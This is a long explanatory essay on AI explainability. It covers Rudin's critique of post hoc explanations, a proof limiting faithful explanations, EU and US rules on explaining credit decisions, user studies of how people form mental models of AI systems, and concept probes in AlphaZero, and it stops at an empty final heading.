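Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should make important decisions using a black box and a second model that explains it. If the second model matched the black box perfectly, people could use it and throw the black box away. Otherwise, it is wrong about some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who receives one cannot tell whether hers is wrong.

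She also considers agreement insufficient, because a second model can make nearly the same predictions from different facts. Criminal history and age correlate with race, so a model could imitate a recidivism score quite accurately with the rule "predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the score had no input for race. This is her main complaint about the ProPublica regression. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

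In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied what happens when readers take such an explanation at face value. Misleading explanations led their participants, who were experts in the field the decisions came from, to trust a black box they should have rejected. An explanation can agree closely with a system's outputs and still fail to reflect its biases, so neither a high agreement score nor a reader's knowledge of the subject is an adequate safeguard. This is more worrying for regulators than the imaginary phone customer's case, because a company with a biased system has a motive to prefer the explanation that hides the bias.

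Rudin's remedy is to use a model that people can read in the first place. She argues that where the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones. Her example for criminal justice has only three rules. In the version that Rudin, Wang and Coker give, the model predicts an arrest if the defendant is

- a man aged 19 or 20,
- aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences, or
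- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

A computer found these rules by searching the data, and Rudin reports that such a model is as accurate as COMPAS. She and her colleagues value it because anyone can see what it does and object, for instance, that it treats young men and young women differently. They do not recommend that courts adopt it.

A short model also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of those with three entries. Judges can see what a short model leaves out and correct for it. Rudin writes that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this.

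Northpointe's representatives replied that their scores are based on criminological theory and serve several purposes, including identifying what help a defendant needs. Rudin and her colleagues answered that the theory has not produced more accurate predictions. Northpointe also described COMPAS as a logistic regression with a small set of transformed inputs. If that is accurate, its formula may be readable, and the company could solve most of the problem by publishing it. By the time of the exchange, Northpointe was trying to make the model public under a patent.

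Secrecy gives companies a reason to invest in models, since a firm could hardly charge for three rules that a judge can memorise. Rudin thinks only policy can solve this problem. For bail and parole, though, the need for investment is a weak argument for secrecy, because academics have built comparable models and published them at no cost to the courts.

Ribeiro and colleagues offer a better reason to keep explaining black boxes. They argue that many of the most accurate models are not readable, and that a method that treats every model as a black box will also work on future models. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images. She hopes to build some readability into those models too, and a few medical systems for reading X-rays now do this. But her evidence that readability does not reduce accuracy comes mostly from data in tables, and it does not carry over to a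 language model that answers questions on any subject.

She also overstates the argument about the wrong 10%. People rely sensibly on imperfect summaries when they know where those summaries fail, which is why Zhu and colleagues ask for disclosure. Her conclusion is still right for COMPAS, because a court gains nothing by risking a wrong explanation when a readable model predicts equally well.

### What a proof from 2026 rules out

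Rudin's dilemma has a mathematical counterpart for harder tasks. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, May 2026) proves that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, and its explanation is both interpretable to humans and completely faithful.

They define each condition so that they can measure it. The complexity of a right answer y to a question x, written C(y|x), is the length of the shortest computer program that produces y from x. A system performs well if it gives the right answer a high probability Q(y|x). An explanation is completely faithful if a computer could work out every one of the system's output probabilities from it, as precisely as anyone likes. Interpretability is too vague to measure, so Suzuki and Wang replace it with length, on the grounds that people cannot take in a very long explanation.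 Leaving aside small correction terms, they prove that

−log Q(y|x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y|x).

A completely faithful explanation can serve as part of a program. A computer can use it to calculate the probability of every possible answer, and then needs only a short code to pick out the right one. The code's length is −log Q(y|x), so the more probable the right answer, the shorter the code. Together, the explanation and the code produce the right answer, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest program that does so.

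Suppose the shortest program for a certain answer takes 8,000 bits, and the system is good enough that the code takes only 1,000. The explanation must take about 7,000 bits, or 1,000 characters of plain text. A person could read that, but it covers only one question. An explanation of the whole system must be at least about as long as the longest explanation any single question requires, which could be enormous for a detailed image.

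Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations of such systems will always be incomplete. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's doubts about strict faithfulness. However, Suzuki and Wang's theorem still allows accurate explanations of part of a system's behaviour, which they recommend researchers aim for. It also allows complete faithfulness where people accept a simpler and less accurate model, or where the task is simple enough for a short model to do well, as Rudin says of predicting arrests. The proof sets no limit on how close a short explanation can come to complete faithfulness. Nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic environment, so the inequality cannot be used to work out how close a given system is to the limit.

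The theorem places almost no constraint on explaining a single refusal of credit, because the answer is yes or no and a very short program can print either word. A lender therefore can't use the theorem as an excuse for not telling one customer why it turned her down.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that her credit score was good, so a general account of what lowers credit scores would hardly have helped her.

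The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK this information. When she tried to enforce that judgment, another court had to decide what the agency must tell her, and it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the regulation.

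The CJEU ruled on case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires this description to be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form".

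The court held that handing over an algorithm does not count as an explanation, because an algorithm is not concise or intelligible enough. The letting agency's table of weights would probably fail for the same reason, even though every number in it is correct. People have a right to an explanation so that they can understand the decision and challenge it, and most cannot do either with a formula. A clear explanation that cited the wrong factors would also fail, because it would not describe what the company applied. The court therefore requires an explanation to be both intelligible and accurate, much as NIST's draft principles did.

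It also suggested that a company could provide them by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the invented phone example, the company could rerun the black box without the recent move, get 10%, and truthfully tell the customer that she would have passed. LIME's formula would wrongly give 20% and another refusal. The company could do this rerun without reading the black box. However, a few reruns would not reveal everything the system uses, so they may not describe the procedure sufficiently on their own.

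The ruling also limits secrecy. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law may not deny access in every case that involves a trade secret. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the state's supreme court ruled in 2016 that judges could keep using COMPAS as advice, provided that the reports they receive carry a warning that Northpointe has not disclosed how it weighs the factors. A defendant cannot use that warning to find a mistake in her score.

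Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a further right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in certain decisions. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including most credit scoring of individuals, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. In a case like CK's, the GDPR would therefore come first. Under the Act as adopted, the article applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, and the article depends on the same classification, so people may not be able to rely on it from that date.

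### The American credit rule

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to state its specific principal reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered. A lender cannot just cite internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

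The American rule requires a lender to list the factors, while the CJEU also requires a company to explain how it used them. LIME's formula for the phone customer names the recent move and the new account, the two facts that the black box used, so a lender who listed them would probably satisfy the American wording. But the formula misdescribes how those facts combine, so a European company that gave it to the customer would have told her something false about how it used her data. A post hoc method that named the wrong facts would fail under both rules.

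The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency responsible for the regulation, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so means they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. This is close to Rudin's position, since lenders would have to give up any model that nobody can explain properly. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation, so lenders still owe applicants accurate reasons, but they no longer have official guidance that a model's complexity is no excuse.

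## A music recommender whose users were taught how it works

Laws that entitle people to accurate reasons are based on the assumption that people can use those reasons. The psychologists Kieras and Bovair tested a similar assumption on a much simpler machine in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1984). They had people learn to operate a control panel, which they introduced as the "phaser bank" of the Starship Enterprise. Some participants first studied a block diagram of the device and a few pages on how it worked, while the others learned by rote.

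In one version of the experiment, participants had to work out the operating steps for themselves while thinking aloud. Those who had studied the diagram reasoned from it and found the right steps in almost the shortest possible time. The rote learners found equally good steps by trial and error, with much more effort. Kieras reports in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that the science-fiction story made no difference.

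Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps people if they can infer directly from that knowledge what to do. For example, an operator who has seen a diagram showing that power reaches one component only through another can infer which switch to turn first. She could not infer this from a description of what the components are made of.

### Fifteen extra minutes of teaching

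In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested whether knowing the mechanism also helps people use a music recommender. Unlike a control panel, a recommender has no correct operating steps, and only the listener can judge whether it is working well. They built AuPair, an internet radio service. Listeners started a station by naming an artist, then corrected its choices by rating songs, saying that a song was too mellow, or telling the station to prefer or avoid artists who fitted a certain description.

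Sixty-two people took part, only one of whom knew any computer science. The researchers gave 32 of them, chosen at random, a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. The other 30 had the same tutorial plus 15 minutes on how AuPair chose its music. Everyone then used AuPair over five days, and the researchers asked them to spend at least two hours on it.

The extra lesson covered, for example, how AuPair decided that two artists were similar. It compared the words that people used about them in sources such as music charts and Facebook pages, and weighted each word by a measure called tf-idf:

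weight = (how often the word describes this artist) × log(number of artists ÷ number of artists the word describes).

In an invented example with 5,000 artists, "oldies" describes 2,500 of them and "Merseybeat" only 50. The base-10 logarithms of 5,000/2,500 and 5,000/50 are about 0.3 and 2, so each use of "Merseybeat" counts almost seven times as much. A listener who knows this will type the rarer word when she wants more music like the Beatles. This is the kind of knowledge Kieras and Bovair found useful, because she can use it to work out what to do.

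The researchers measured understanding with six multiple-choice questions about which action would best achieve a certain result. Each answer scored +1 or −1, multiplied by a confidence rating from 1 to 4, so totals could range from −24 to +24. Listeners who had the extra lesson scored higher than those who hadn't, both immediately afterwards (p = 0.004) and five days later (p < 0.001). Neither group's average changed significantly between the two tests. The lesson therefore improved understanding and its effect lasted, but using AuPair taught people little about how it worked.

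The evidence that the lesson led to better music is weaker. The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with their playlists (p = 0.13), and listeners with higher final scores were not significantly more satisfied either. AuPair's small library may have hidden some benefit, because listeners' corrections could not add artists that it lacked.

Kulesza and colleagues put more weight on changes in understanding. Listeners whose scores rose most over the five days were more likely to feel that correcting the station was worth the effort, although this explained only 7% of the variation in their answers. Among those who had the extra lesson, bigger improvements went with more corrections (r = 0.39), but the other group showed no such link (r = 0.01). The researchers took this as a sign that understanding had led to the corrections rather than the reverse. But with groups this small,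 the difference between the two correlations is not significant (p is about 0.13), and listeners who experimented more may simply have learned more.

Participants who were taught how AuPair worked found it no more mentally demanding than those who learned only its controls. Of the 30 who were taught how it worked, 22 gained confidence in their ability to use unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the 32 in the other group.

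### The illusion of explanatory depth

Listeners without the extra lesson also became more confident that they understood AuPair. At the start, they rated their confidence in their account of it at an average of 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for those who had the lesson. Five days later the averages were 5.25 and 5.3, although the gap in actual understanding had not closed.

Psychologists have found similar overconfidence about everyday objects. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. They then asked them to explain step by step how each one works, and to rate their understanding again. The ratings fell because people discovered that they could not explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They suggested that people mistake seeing the parts of a device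 for knowing how the parts work together.

AuPair's listeners had to list how they thought it made its decisions before they rated their confidence, and their confidence still rose. One possible reason is that gaps in an explanation are easier to notice for a zip than for a recommender. Someone who cannot say what makes the teeth lock together can tell that a step is missing. But a listener who thinks AuPair chooses songs by the mood of their lyrics has an explanation that seems complete, and every song that suits her seems to confirm it.

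### Soundness and completeness

Teachers are expensive, so a system would usually have to supply its own explanations, and designers have to decide how much to simplify them. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished between simplifying an explanation by making it less *sound* and by making it less *complete*. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system. "No rental history" was a sound but incomplete explanation of the letting agency's decision, while "unstable employment" was unsound.

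The researchers tested this on a new recommender. It searched the records of 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose tastes were closest to the listener's, and collected other artists those people played. It then chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as loudness and tempo. Seventeen people took part, five in the medium group and four in each of the other three. They listened to up to eight recommended songs with explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it.

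| Soundness | Completeness | Account of how it chose songs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Examples from the 100 trees | Three of the four best scores for understanding; generally high trust |
| Medium | Medium | One tree that imitated the 100 | Mostly low scores |
| High | Low | Examples from the 100 trees | Among the worst scores |
| Low | High | A single feature, such as loudness | Second-best average score; the three lowest trust ratings |

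The people given the fullest explanations understood the system best, and most of them trusted the explanations. The researchers had expected the fullest version to overwhelm people and the medium one to strike the best balance. People whose explanations were highly complete also thought that studying them was worth the effort, even when soundness was low.

Kulesza and colleagues' scoring method partly explains this result. They subtracted each person's incorrect statements about the system from the correct ones, so people who had received more facts had more to repeat. They also counted it as an error to say that the system followed a single path through one decision tree, which is how the medium explanation described it. This was fair, because the description was false, but it meant that people lost points for believing the simplified account they had been given. With four or five people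 per group, the results justify a larger experiment but not firm conclusions.

Participants were poor judges of which kind of simplification they had received. On a 21-point scale, their ratings of soundness and completeness differed by only 1.5 points on average. Some who saw the one-feature version noticed that something was wrong, though. One could not understand why it kept mentioning loudness and never energy.

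In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) describe a system that showed users how it had made each prediction and let them correct that reasoning. Suppose a text classifier files a message about a Toronto baseball team under "hockey" because it contains the word "Canada". A traditional program only lets the user move the message to the right folder, whereas explanatory debugging lets her tell the program that "Canada" is a poor sign of hockey, which also corrects how it treats other messages.

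Participants understood this system 52% better than people who used a traditional one, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. This is stronger evidence of a practical benefit than AuPair provided, and it fits Kieras and Bovair's conclusion, because each explanation described something the user could change. But the experiment tested the explanations and the new controls together, so the controls may account for much of the gain in efficiency.

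### What people assume when nobody tells them

Every participant in the 2013 study thought at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One participant read the complete list of its inputs several times and then asked whether it considered lyrics. The participants seem to have assumed that the computer judged music by voices and lyrics, as people do.

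Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) built on this tendency in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, where they propose that people initially expect an AI to decide as they would. In their theory, people who see an explanation compare it with the one they would have given for a particular conclusion, and the closer the match, the more they believe that the AI reached that conclusion.

They tested the theory with 89 photographs and a neural network that labels images. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels the network had given. One group of 41 saw only the photograph. Another 46 also saw a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the network. The theory gives the probability of each label as

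P(label | map) ∝ P(label) × e^(−λ(1 − s)).

P(label) is how likely people think the label is without the map. The score s measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the map is to the areas people would mark themselves to justify that label, and λ sets how much this similarity matters. The researchers measured s by having other participants draw around those areas.

In one trial, people leaned towards "toaster" until the map led them to conclude, correctly, that the network had chosen "quill". Suppose, using invented figures, that they start at 70% for "toaster" and 30% for "quill", that λ is 4, and that the map has a similarity of 0.3 to what they would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to what they would mark for a quill. The map then multiplies the odds of "quill" over "toaster" by e², or about 7.4, which raises the probability of "quill" from 30% to 76%.

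Without maps, people expected the network to be right in 73% of trials. It was right about only 30 of the 89 photographs, because the researchers deliberately chose many that it got wrong. The maps made people about 14 percentage points better at predicting the network when it was wrong, and slightly worse when it was right. The maps made predictions worse for 33 of the photographs. Across all 89, the theory's predictions correlated strongly with people's answers (0.86).

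This supports the second half of the theory better than the first. The photographs were easy for people to label, so someone who thinks "it will see what I see" gives the same answers as someone who thinks "computers are usually right". To tell these beliefs apart, researchers would need photographs that people tend to mislabel.

People can at least try a few questions on a language model before they rely on it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied what people conclude from such a trial. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 kinds of test.

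For most random pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change anyone's expectations about the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, should not affect expectations about arithmetic. People were more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer than after a right one, especially if the question looked easy. They seemed to reason about the model much as they would about a person, who would be very unlikely to pass college physics without knowing basic arithmetic.

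Language models do not always follow this pattern. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football team, then failed on an almost identical problem. Vafa and colleagues show that such gaps can make a more capable model perform worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who knows the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it is always right. She concludes that the second can do all mathematics, gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of problem, and gets a wrong answer a third of the time.

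They then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' actual answers. When errors in either direction counted equally, GPT-4 scored best, with 0.569 out of 1. When mistakes were so serious that a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 scored worst, with 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca scored best, with 0.392. The researchers concluded that the largest models made people overconfident, but the scores in the second case differed only slightly. The models are also long out of date. Today's models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, though the remaining mistakes may still be hard to predict.

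### Worse at spotting mistakes

The strongest evidence against showing people the real mechanism as a remedy for their unreliable default assumptions comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In its four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, a simple weighted sum. Some could see the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two facts about each apartment, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Everyone saw all eight facts, and both versions of the model predicted the same price for almost every apartment, so only the presentation of the model differed.

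In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-fact formula were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it best by the standard of simulatability. Yet on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other people followed an eight-fact black box (p = 0.5). Most people would have made better estimates by copying the model than by adjusting its prices.

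The researchers also included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not (p = 0.003). The result was the same in a second experiment, with prices closer to the US average.

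Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two causes. One was *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People who could see the formula had correctly guessed that the model would give a high price, and this may have pulled up their own estimates. People with the black box came closer to a sensible price, though their guesses of the model's price were too low. They apparently assumed that the model would take the odd layout into account, which is the projection that Yang and colleagues describe.

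The other possible cause was information overload. People busy with the weights may not have noticed the odd layout. The last two experiments help separate the causes. When participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. In the final experiment, participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, and the disadvantage returned, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole cause. The disadvantage disappeared again when a message in red warned people about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

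This suggests that attention played a role, but "overload" seems too strong, since the final experiment used only the two-fact formula. The formula may simply have drawn people's attention to bathrooms and floor area and away from the number of bedrooms, which it did not include.

The researchers used the model's weights, which put a very high price on bathrooms, to work out which apartments it would misjudge. The participants had the same information, but nobody had asked them to look for the model's weak points. The experiments therefore do not show that readable models are a mistake, and the researchers do not advise against building them. The researchers suggest that a system should warn users about unusual cases, ask for their own judgment first, and perhaps hide its workings until users ask to see them. The participants were laypeople pricing apartments, so it is unclear whether this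 would suit doctors or loan officers.

### Measures that disagree

If researchers had tested only simulatability, the visible two-fact formula would have looked like a clear success. Measures of understanding often conflict in this way, because researchers use "understanding" for several things that do not always go together. AuPair's two groups ended up equally confident but scored differently on the quiz. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula reported more confidence in its predictions than people who saw the eight-fact black box, but did not follow them more closely. In the 2013 music study, people who understood the recommender better were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with its recommendations.

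Predictions also reveal little about why a person is wrong. According to *How to Answer Why* (Schrills and Franke, 2020), a mental model can lack a relevant fact, include an irrelevant one, or connect facts wrongly. A user of a diabetes program might not know that it uses the time of day, which matters because meals affect blood sugar. Another might wrongly think it uses blood sugar differently in patients who already have diabetes. Both could make the same wrong prediction, but they would need different explanations.

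Schrills and Franke propose that researchers build a mock AI with known rules, let people watch it classify patients, and then ask them to reconstruct the rules from a list of if-then clauses. Comparing their rules with the real ones would show each mistake in their understanding. Schrills and Franke had not yet tried this. A large neural network also has no short list of rules to compare with, so asking people to predict its outputs over a wide range of cases is probably the best available test, provided that the cases include some where the system fails.

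### Changing the user or changing the explanation

Most of these experiments lasted less than a day, while people may use a system at work for years. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that such users develop three mental models: one of the subject, one of how the AI processes information, and one of what they and the AI each do better. They suggest that background on the data would improve the first, explanations of the AI's reasoning the second, and feedback on results the third. They offer this as a framework for future experiments and have not tested it.

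They also warn that a user's view of the subject may come to match the AI's more closely, so that she can no longer catch its mistakes. A pilot study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggests that this can happen quickly. People who could see the model's two-fact formula began to price new apartments more like the model did, even before they saw its predictions. This helps when the model is right, but if it overvalues bathrooms, its users will start to overvalue them too.

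Designers can also fit the explanation to what users already believe, instead of teaching them how the system works, as AuPair's lesson did. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. The interviewees trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and distrusted long reviews, contradictions and repeated urging to buy. The researchers wrote these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified reviews and gave reasons of the same kind. A second set of instructions asked it to turn the reasons into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" for shoppers.

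They then asked 166 people to compare these written explanations with a standard method that colours the words that most influenced a classifier. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour the written explanations, average ratings ranged from 0.83 for lower mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction, with trust at 1.22. Participants found the coloured words arbitrary, and many could not see what they meant.

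People clearly preferred the written explanations, but the study provides little evidence that they understood the classifier better. Ratings of satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, so the questionnaire may mostly have measured how much people liked the explanations in general. The coloured words came from a different classifier, so people were comparing explanations of two different systems. The high trust scores are also unsurprising because the instructions called for trustworthy explanations. ChatGPT had classified all the reviews correctly, which left no mistakes for people to catch.

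Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither faithfulness nor behaviour, and argue that people can make sense of an output without a faithful explanation. But if Yang and colleagues are right, an explanation persuades people to the extent that it resembles their own, so one built from users' beliefs should be convincing whether or not those beliefs are true. One interviewee thought fake reviews were long and polished until they saw how the system had classified some, and an explanation designed around that belief might have kept them from changing their mind.

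## Chess programs with and without human knowledge

Fitting an explanation to what people already believe is riskiest when the system is better at the task than they are, as in chess. Programs have beaten the best human players since 1997, and some of the strongest learned the game without any human advice. People also judge chess programs almost entirely by whether they win, which is a very pure form of Hammond's correspondence standard.

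### From grandmasters' advice to self-play

A chess program usually cannot calculate every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and estimates which side is better off in the positions it reaches. Traditionally, this estimate was a weighted sum, much like the letting agency's formula. Experts chose features such as extra pieces, the safety of the king and the pieces' freedom to move, and programmers gave each one a weight. For example, White might get +1.0 for an extra pawn, +0.3 for pieces with more freedom to move and −0.6 for an exposed king, for a total of +0.7.

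The program calculates as if each side will pick its best move. Suppose it has found that one of White's moves guarantees her at least +0.2. If it then finds a Black reply to another of her moves that leaves her at −3, it can reject that White move without examining Black's other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta search, saves a lot of work without changing which move the program chooses.

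IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Its special chips examined 100 to 200 million positions a second, but Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, also credit its complex evaluation function, which grandmasters had helped to refine. Engineers could also take expertise from old games, as Anantharaman did when he adjusted the weights in a version of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, so that its moves agreed with those of human masters as often as possible.

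Deep Blue's moves were not easy to explain, even though its weights were readable. The weights showed why one position scored +0.7, but the program chose each move by comparing many millions of positions.

Experts found it much harder to write a good evaluation function for Go than for chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, instead used neural networks, some to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), researchers first trained it to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs and then had it play against itself. AlphaGo still learned from human expertise, but nobody had to put that expertise into words the way MYCIN's specialists did.

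AlphaGo Zero did not learn from human games. According to Google DeepMind (2017), it started with random moves, learned only by playing itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability p for each move and an expected result v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its weights are random at first. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learns:

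1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it tries out many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and those it has rarely tried.
2. It records the share of these trials that it spent on each move, π.
3. At the end of the game it records the result, z.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a penalty on large weights.

The first term shrinks as the predicted result approaches the real one, and the second shrinks as the network's probabilities approach the search's. Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 10%, but continuations that begin with it turn out well, so the search spends 70% of its trials on it. Training moves the network's probability from 10% towards 70%, so the next search starts from a better guess.

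AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, a champion program with a hand-built evaluation function, after four hours of training in which 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The programs ran on different hardware, so the score does not isolate the effect of leaving out human knowledge.

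### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks such results follow a pattern. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that exploit computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who plan for the computers they have will build in human knowledge because it helps immediately. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, which general methods such as search and learning can use and hand-written knowledge cannot.

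Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov supports combining search with human expertise. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, recalls in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that after losing to Kasparov in 1996, the team doubled the machine's size and speed but also "added a lot more knowledge about chess". Sutton simplifies this history when he counts Deep Blue as an early example of his argument and writes that researchers who had relied on human understanding of chess "were not good losers" when deep search won. AlphaZero is much better evidence for that argument.

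Even AlphaZero depended partly on its designers' knowledge of games, though this was knowledge about how to learn rather than how to play. The designers supplied the rules, the search method and the form of the network. Silver and colleagues explain that the network suited Go particularly well because Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board. It suited chess less well, since pawns, for example, have special moves on certain rows, but the method still worked.

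A more serious reply comes from the economist Brad DeLong (2025), who accepts in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* that general methods keep winning but asks on what range of problems. Chess has exact rules and a definite result, and it allows almost unlimited practice, but a medical program could not learn to treat meningitis by prescribing at random to millions of patients. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) also points out that AlphaZero's general learning method was applied to only three games, with a separately trained network for each, and that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

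Sutton's argument concerns performance and doesn't address whether people can understand what a self-taught system has learned. If AlphaZero's network had nothing in common with human ideas about chess, even a perfectly faithful explanation of its moves would be of little use. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason to look for human concepts inside the network.

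### Looking for human concepts inside AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the final version of that study, used *probes*. A probe is a small formula used to predict a concept's value from the numbers inside a network. Suppose the concept is having both bishops. The researchers label each position 1 if the player to move has both and 0 if not. They run the positions through AlphaZero and record the numbers that one layer produces. They then fit a weighted sum of those numbers to the labels, leaving AlphaZero unchanged, and test it on new positions. If the probe predicts the labels of these new positions well, the layer contains information about bishops in an easily readable form.

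McGrath and colleagues fitted probes for well over 100 concepts, many of them taken from Stockfish's evaluation function. They fitted most probes to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on another 30,000, repeating this for every layer and for many stages of training. A probe could succeed just because the concept is obvious from the board, so they also fitted probes to the raw input and to the untrained network. Many concepts were much easier to read from the trained network than from either.

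A separate analysis tested how well human concepts predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. The table combines the results with findings on AlphaZero's opening moves.

| Training steps | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the value of the pieces) and space begin to predict the estimate |
| 8,000–32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to count, and matter much more from 32,000 |
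| 25,000–60,000 | Standard opening moves replace nearly random ones |
| 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces are close to those that human players use |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His assessment roughly matches the order in the table.

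AlphaZero's play developed somewhat differently from human chess, though. In early recorded games, people overwhelmingly opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, then adopted other first moves over the centuries. AlphaZero began with all first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Separate training runs also settled on different replies to one famous opening. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two others strongly preferred a different reply that many experts consider just as good.

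The match with human concepts was also incomplete. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, Black was about to lose a queen in an exchange. They suggest that AlphaZero's network looks slightly ahead, whereas Stockfish does this only in its search. The probe labelled "Stockfish's score" was therefore measuring something slightly different. Most of what they found in the later layers had no human name.

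A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the concept. A probe could probably estimate an applicant's age from her years of rental history, even though the letting agency's formula has no input for age. Similarly, probes could read Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which concerns combinations of pieces, from AlphaZero's early layers, but the score had almost no weight in predicting who AlphaZero expected to win.

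### Teaching grandmasters something new

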